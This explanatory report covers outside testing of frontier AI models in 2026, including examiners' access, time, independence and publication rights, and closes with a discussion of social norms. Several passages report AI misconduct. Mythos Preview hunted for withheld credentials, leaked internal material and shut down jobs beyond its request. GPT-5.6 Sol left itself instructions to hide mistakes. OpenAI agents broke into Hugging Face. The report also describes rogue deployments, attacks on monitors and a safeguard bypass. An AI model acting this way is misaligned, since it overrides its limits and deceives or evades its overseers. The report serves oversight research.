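# Outside review of frontier AI models before release: informal expectations and legal duties

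## Frontier models, the stages of release, and who examines them from outside

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, answer expert questions in most fields and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build them, including the American companies Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI. Legislators define the category differently, often by the amount of computation used to train the model.

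Since 2023 these companies have increasingly let outsiders examine new models before public release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of unfinished versions since GPT-4, which came out that year. In May 2026, after Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to government testing, McCann (2026) wrote in *The New Standard* of a "growing, if informal, expectation" that frontier models should undergo external scrutiny before public release. How much this expectation requires of a developer depends on what counts as release, who examines the model, and how.

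### The dangers that testers look for

Models' ability to help with cyberattacks has caused the most alarm in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, mostly without human guidance. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also found a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The same model can help a defender fix such flaws or an attacker exploit them.

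The worry with biological and chemical weapons is that a model might supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. Developers try to measure this in uplift trials, which compare how people do on a task with and without the model. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's capabilities, risks and tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from already known kinds of these weapons as "very low but not negligible", given its safeguards.

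Loss of human control covers cases where the model acts against the wishes of the people running it. In a separate risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a model that has wide access inside an organisation and tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research.

### The examiners

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, but had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. AI Safety Newsletter's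 *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations.

Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests what models can do and how well developers' safeguards hold. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models.

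Outside government, the best-known examiner is METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long and how difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, and tests whether they could escape their developers' control. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, which compared the model with pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models. Some testers have a narrower focus. Andon Labs, for example, told early versions of Mythos Preview to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, and the model behaved more aggressively than its predecessors.

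### One model, several releases

The history of Claude Mythos shows how many steps lie between a model's training and its general use. During training, the developer saves successive versions of the model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which lets testers see what the model can do without safeguards.

Anthropic had previously let its staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as it passed the routine checks made during training. After early signs in the training of Mythos Preview pointed to a large jump in ability, the company instead kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while its own alignment, interpretability and security specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no evidence of coherent hidden goals. Research leadership then lifted the block, and internal deployment (a developer's use of a model for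 its own work) began on 24 February 2026.

Outside groups tested the model before its launch on 7 April, six weeks later. They included METR, the research group Epoch AI, and government organisations and partners whom Anthropic does not name. Some of them tested an early snapshot. External examiners usually get access at this stage, late in development and before an announcement. OpenAI described a similar process for its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of developers' answers to the nonprofit's questionnaire. It said outside assessors had received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates.

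Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release on 7 April. It published a full system card but announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's skill at breaking into software. Its safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

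The general public first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released an upgraded model in two forms (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners.

Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a classifier (a small AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocks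 the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*; Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

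Fable 5 thus came back with different protections than it had at launch, and in October Anthropic again changed how security professionals can use its strongest models, introducing three tiers of access. Changes like these give examiners a reason to test a model again. CAISI and UK AISI had already done so with earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found vulnerabilities in successive versions of the company's classifiers before and after deployment.

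OpenAI, like Anthropic, released a model in steps. The US government restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the same summer, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anyone who wants outside testing "before release" therefore has to choose which date counts as the release. For the Mythos models, it could be 24 February, when staff began using the first of them; the unannounced day when the first partners began using it; 7 April, when Anthropic made the partner programme public; or 9 June, when everyone got access to the upgraded version.

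### Releases that nobody can undo

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers used it over the internet, and the model ran on computers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone can then download them, run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Even if the developer deletes the original files, copies remain on other people's machines, where a new classifier or an export order would not affect them.

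OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in 2025. METR advised the company on its risk assessment and later published a summary, which METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists among its work. The argument for examining models before release is strongest for open-weight models, because anything a tester finds afterwards can serve as a warning but cannot change the copies already in circulation.

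### Danger before release

Weights can also leave a company without its consent. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, includes theft among the dangers. METR reasoned that testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense when the risk falls mainly on the buyer, as with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys or clinical trials for medical devices. But a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

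METR described several ways this could happen. Thieves could copy the weights, a risk that begins when training ends and lasts as long as the weights exist and security is weak, even if nobody is using the model. Employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue unintended goals during internal use, sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent these earlier harms. METR added that companies that build models in secret expose the public to these risks without its knowledge or consent.

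METR called pre-release testing probably necessary, because it can prevent outsiders from misusing a model, but insufficient. It also asked developers to forecast capabilities before training, secure the weights, monitor internal use, disclose how they decide such matters and protect whistleblowers. At a minimum, it wrote, developers should test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company.

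Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview in the six weeks before the announcement tested part of this argument. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In several cases, the model searched computer memory for passwords and keys that staff had withheld from it. It once posted internal technical material on a public website. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop a single job, and it shut down every similar job that colleagues were running. Anthropic judged that the model was recklessly pursuing its assigned tasks and had no hidden aims, and that the risk was manageable. The company also admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

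METR was right about timing, because an examination tied to the launch would have come after the worst behaviour. But Anthropic had done roughly what METR set as the minimum, a check before widespread internal use, and the check missed the most serious problems. Anthropic said that the behaviour was rare and appeared in long working sessions that its automated tests could not imitate well, and that a 24-hour limit drew attention to blatant failures. Monitoring of real use revealed the incidents. The episode therefore supports METR's call for monitoring more strongly than its call for earlier tests. It provides no evidence about theft or about misuse by employees, and the account of it comes from Anthropic itself.

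METR has since tried examining companies without waiting for a model launch. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026 it assessed the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's countermeasures, and it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have dropped out without the public learning of it. METR nevertheless wrote in its *Progress Report March* (2026) that, for risks from misaligned models, periodically assessing a whole company was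 much more promising than assessing one model at its public launch. Apollo Research has called for third-party assessments at an earlier stage, during training runs.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

Outside examiners do several different things, though people often call all of them "testing". An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One of the outside partners that tested Mythos Preview ran it on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with the outdated software and reused passwords found in real ones. It was the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a range that simulated industrial control equipment. The ranges had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one. However, the model was still improving when it reached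 the limit on how much text it could process, so the scores are a lower bound on its ability.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try whatever might work. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The government learned of the Amazon bypass within days of the launch. Anthropic maintains that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which may well be true. Even so, a red team's failure to break a model's safeguards shows only that those testers did not succeed in the time they had.

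An audit checks whether a developer's controls and claims meet a stated standard. Full audits of frontier developers are hard to find, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the evidence for one part of a report that Anthropic wrote about itself. The reviewers saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and its answers to more than two dozen questions. A financial auditor would go further and measure the report against a fixed set of rules. METR has also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

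## What makes scrutiny external, and how deep it goes

External scrutiny means examination by people who do not work for the developer. That condition is easy to meet, even for a reviewer with a financial stake in the developer. Microsoft's AI red team spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR tested several of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do so because the models' weights were already public, so these tests came after release.

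The value of an outside examination depends on who chooses and pays the examiner, what access the examiner gets to the model, how long the work can last, what the developer reveals about training and safeguards, whether the examiner may publish, and whether a bad result can delay the release.

### Who chooses and pays

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

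This pressure exists even when developers don't pay reviewers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI. The two groups said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

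Donors fund METR, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. Several of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Few people outside the large companies have the skills to test these models, so some movement of staff between developers and evaluators is hard to avoid.

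Commercial ties are easier to rule out, but Anthropic has not done so. In September 2026 it named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter published the same month as the appointment, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a condition Accenture does not meet.

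Government institutes pay their own staff, but they still need developers to grant them access, and another government can block it. The Trump administration temporarily blocked American developers from giving UK AISI early access to models. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

In 2024, more than 200 independent researchers signed a letter asking AI developers for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test AI systems responsibly. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes their complaint that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that auditors feared losing their accounts. A safe harbor would protect the most independent examiners, those no company has chosen, but it would do little before release,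 when outsiders cannot reach a closed model without the developer's help.

### Access to the model

Black-box access, the most limited kind, lets an examiner send requests through an interface and read the answers. Google gave outside groups this kind of access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. This is enough to show how a product responds to ordinary users. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, the examiner cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference matters if someone later breaks the safeguards or steals the weights. Examiners can find out which is true by testing a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards.

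Some examiners can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. All four companies in METR's assessment of early 2026 gave METR the raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models. A few specialists go further and study the model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network, to find out what produces an answer.

Recent academic work supports giving evaluators more than black-box access when they test agents. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators must check every step an agent takes as well as its final result, because an agent with tools can reach a high score by a shortcut. Such testing is expensive. Usage fees for some agents on one cybersecurity benchmark were tens of thousands of dollars per agent. Agents also produce so much text that evaluators use other AI systems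 to search it, and those systems make mistakes too. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used AI systems this way and acknowledged the limits.

Knowing how a product is built can change the result of a test. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team used early access to study the system's design and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

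Deep access doesn't ensure that test results will hold in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the test settings.

### Time

Developers and evaluators have published how long some tests lasted. miclchen collected the figures up to April 2026 with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. The main ones are these:

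| Model and launch | Examiner | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About two and a half months before launch (inferred from dates) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
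| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

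From September 2024 on, every examiner in the table worked for three weeks or less. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for a substantially new system, and the EU's Code of Practice treats the same period as appropriate for most tests. Of these later cases, only GPT-5 came close, as METR got a first version of the model exactly 20 business days before the launch.

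Short tests tend to understate what a model can do, because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that get the best results. METR said after testing o3 that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. It had received two versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch.

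These figures do not establish how long outside testers usually get. Many models had outside tests of unpublished length, which may have been longer or shorter. Nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google appears once in miclchen's full list, with "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Meta and xAI do not appear. The list also omits models that no outsider tested, which should count as zero, so an average taken from it would overstate how much time the industry gives testers. The dates can also make testing look more thorough than it was, because access a week before launch does not mean a week of testing, and the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

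### Training, safeguards and staff

Testing a finished model shows what it does, but often not why. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI found while training GPT-5.6 Sol that the model left instructions telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. An outsider who receives only the final model is unlikely to discover such instructions or work out which part of the training encouraged them.

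A company's internal safeguards are just as hard to judge from outside. In two exercises in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, the second time with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

Outsiders also have to know what to ask for. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR received existing internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. The Hugging Face investigation went less smoothly, and METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits instead of the two days they had planned. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Investigators with less patience or less freedom to return would have written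 their report from the incomplete set.

Companies have reasons to withhold information from evaluators. The same evaluator may work with a competitor next month, and training details are worth a great deal of money. Attackers can also break into an evaluator's systems. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys (for models already public) and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

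### Control of the report and of the release

Findings that stay inside a company can improve its product, but customers and regulators cannot act on them. Some existing contracts let developers bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, according to Reuters, which saw one such contract. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

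A developer can influence a report even if it has no right to veto it. OpenAI removed non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They said they had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it wrote a private report for each, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public version. Readers can take such editing into account only if the evaluator is free to say what was left out.

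None of the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced lets an outside evaluator delay a model's release. The developer receives the findings and decides. Findings must also arrive early enough to inform that decision, and METR gave its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch. The one clear case in which an outsider's finding took frontier models off the market, the 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came after release and depended on the government's export powers.

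### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced the deepest arrangement so far. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak to other companies METR works with, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. METR also keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff,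 so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed material.

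Anthropic grants outside evaluators three tiers of rights, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic published in August.

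Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks, but conceded that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes his reasoning that large banks get teams of examiners backed by decades of practice, while METR's six could spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none. More staff would not remove a second difference, which is that the law requires banks to admit their examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

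### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can, depending on the task, see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the responsible staff.

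Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. Six of its people will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough, and the two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

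OpenAI's rules on what outside assessors can publish are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement and adds that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's announced terms also let it ask assessors to delay publication.

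Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

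Employees may also have become more careful about what they tell outside assessors. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whichever account is right, assessors who rely on staff to volunteer information will learn less if staff fear for their jobs.

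### Voluntary standards

OpenAI is right that nobody has settled how embedded assessment should work, though several groups have published rules for parts of it. The AEF-1 standard covers how outside evaluations should be run. Another standard, STREAM, lists what companies should disclose to show that their tests were rigorous, and so far it mainly covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons. METR contributed to both. In May 2026, OpenAI published its own guide to trustworthy third-party evaluations. *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) describes the guide as a call to move beyond simple questions and answers.

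The debate in autumn 2026 was mostly about independence. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' open letter, which also asks for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and the limits of their access.

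The next day, Anthropic set out four conditions of its own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists what an evaluator needs: expertise, economic and operational independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio does not meet the fourth condition because it needs approval to publish, and Accenture's fees and joint business with Anthropic raise doubts about whether it meets the second. Anthropic says these partnerships are at an early stage and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. For now, METR is the only one of Anthropic's evaluators that comes close to meeting all four conditions.

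### Three cases compared

The table grades three kinds of outside examination. In the first, reviewers spend a few days using a model through its ordinary interface, under a confidentiality agreement. The second is UK AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, which covered ChatGPT Agent and the then-unreleased GPT-5. The third is METR's team at Anthropic.

| | A few days of interface access | UK AISI at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
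|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and pay | Weak: the developer chooses and may pay | Good: public money, though OpenAI had to agree | Fair: Anthropic chose, donors pay |
| Access | Weak: answers only | Strong: versions with some safeguards lifted | Strong: the same internal tools as the company's risk teams |
| Time | Weak | Good: continuing work with weekly meetings | Strong: continuing presence |
| Training and safeguards | Weak: little beyond what the public knows | Fair: safeguard policies and prototypes | Strong, apart from architecture |
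| Publication | Weak: needs consent | Fair: OpenAI published an account | Good: no veto, narrow redactions |
| Power to delay release | None | None | None |

The first case is a brief outside test, which can reveal warning signs but is too limited to call an external review. METR's predecessor, ARC, examined GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's statement that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version and further training of the model by ARC itself.

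UK AISI's work counts as external scrutiny on the question it addressed. The institute could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as monitors. It submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with changes that included retraining models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The weakness is that the public heard about this work from OpenAI. Government testers can publish their own findings, as the American and British institutes did in 2024 with a joint assessment of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that jailbreaks could draw out answers the model should have withheld, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. CAISI was reportedly told in June 2026 to stop publishing, so the public may get only the developer's account of some later tests.

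Calling a team "embedded" does not guarantee that it provides external scrutiny. Of the three, METR's team at Anthropic has the strongest claim to do so, although it reviews the company over time and need not examine any particular model before release. Apollo's project at OpenAI is a genuine review of four specific claims. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to contract research because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

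## When a common practice becomes a norm

Developers can have different reasons for letting outsiders test their models, and the reason matters once testing becomes slow or embarrassing. A company that tests because it finds the results useful will stop when they no longer are, but one that believes others expect it to test has a reason to continue. An observer cannot easily tell the two apart while both are still testing.

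People often say "norm" when they mean something else. The table separates five things by what critics could fairly say if a developer released a model without outside testing.

| | Why developers test | What critics could say about a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | Testing suits each of them | At most, that the developer was unwise |
| Pledge | They promised to | It broke its word |
| Social norm | They expect others to test and to think that everyone should | It failed to do what any developer should |
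| Soft law | A non-binding official text asks them to | It departed from a published standard |
| Law | A binding rule requires it | It acted illegally |

A pledge commits only the company that makes it. If people criticise a developer for skipping an outside review it never promised, they must be relying on a more general expectation.

Soft law is a loose term for written standards that governments or international bodies issue or endorse without making them binding. Some soft law has indirect legal effects. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

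Laws are also more explicit than social norms. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a legal norm as a state rule that specifies whom it covers, what they must do and what the penalty is. Usually nobody can say when a social norm began, and people enforce it informally, through gossip, shaming or blacklisting.

### What people expect of each other

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, defines norms by the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow them. Her chapter *Diagnosing Norms* starts with patterns of behaviour that involve no norm. People use umbrellas when it rains, for example, and would do so even if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri calls such a pattern a custom, though international lawyers use that word for a kind of law.

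Bicchieri defines a descriptive norm as a pattern that people prefer to follow provided they believe most of their "reference network" follows it. In fashion, for example, someone who wears high heels because her circle does will stop when the circle stops. The reference network is the people whose conduct or opinion matters to the choice. For an AI developer, it might include rival developers, large customers, governments and its own staff.

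A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that most of their reference network follows it and that most of the network thinks they should follow it. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Both are separate from a person's own view of what is right, so someone can follow a norm she dislikes because she believes her neighbours approve of it.

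*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's earlier book *The Grammar of Society*, states the definition more formally. A rule for a given type of situation is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows the rule and prefers to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them. The people who actually follow the rule are those for whom these conditions are met. A norm can therefore exist while few people follow it, because many would follow it if they believed that enough others did and expected them to. Bicchieri sets no figure for "large enough", but in a small group she would expect it to mean everyone.

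Social norms matter most when following them requires a sacrifice. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The table applies her payoffs to two developers, A and B, each deciding whether to wait for outside tests or launch at once.

| What the developers do | A's payoff | A's ranking if it cares only about payoff | A's ranking if it follows the norm |
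|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| A launches, B waits | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Both launch | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| A waits, B launches | 0 | 4th | 4th |

If A cares only about its payoff, it launches no matter what B does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B waits and 1 rather than 0 if B launches. If B reasons the same way, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. If A follows the norm, it waits when it expects B to wait but launches when it expects B to launch. The norm makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since a credible rumour that B is about to skip the tests could be enough to make A skip them too.

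To detect such conditional preferences, researchers can tell one group how earlier participants behaved, tell a second group nothing, and compare what the two groups do. Nobody can run that experiment on a handful of AI companies. A simpler method is to ask people what they would do if most others stopped, but executives have a reason to give the answer that makes them look good.

### Criticism and obligation

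*In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) restates the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's theory as two conditions for a rule: enough members of a group regularly behave in a certain way, and enough of them treat that behaviour as a standard for judging one another. Most people walk across the street instead of skipping, but they regard someone who skips as merely unusual. Most people also cross at a crosswalk, and some regard a jaywalker as doing something wrong. On Hart's theory, that critical attitude turns a regular pattern into a rule.

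Fear of punishment cannot replace this attitude. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart concluded that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats gives us the idea of a rule. A developer that submits its models only because officials might otherwise block the launch is responding to a threat.

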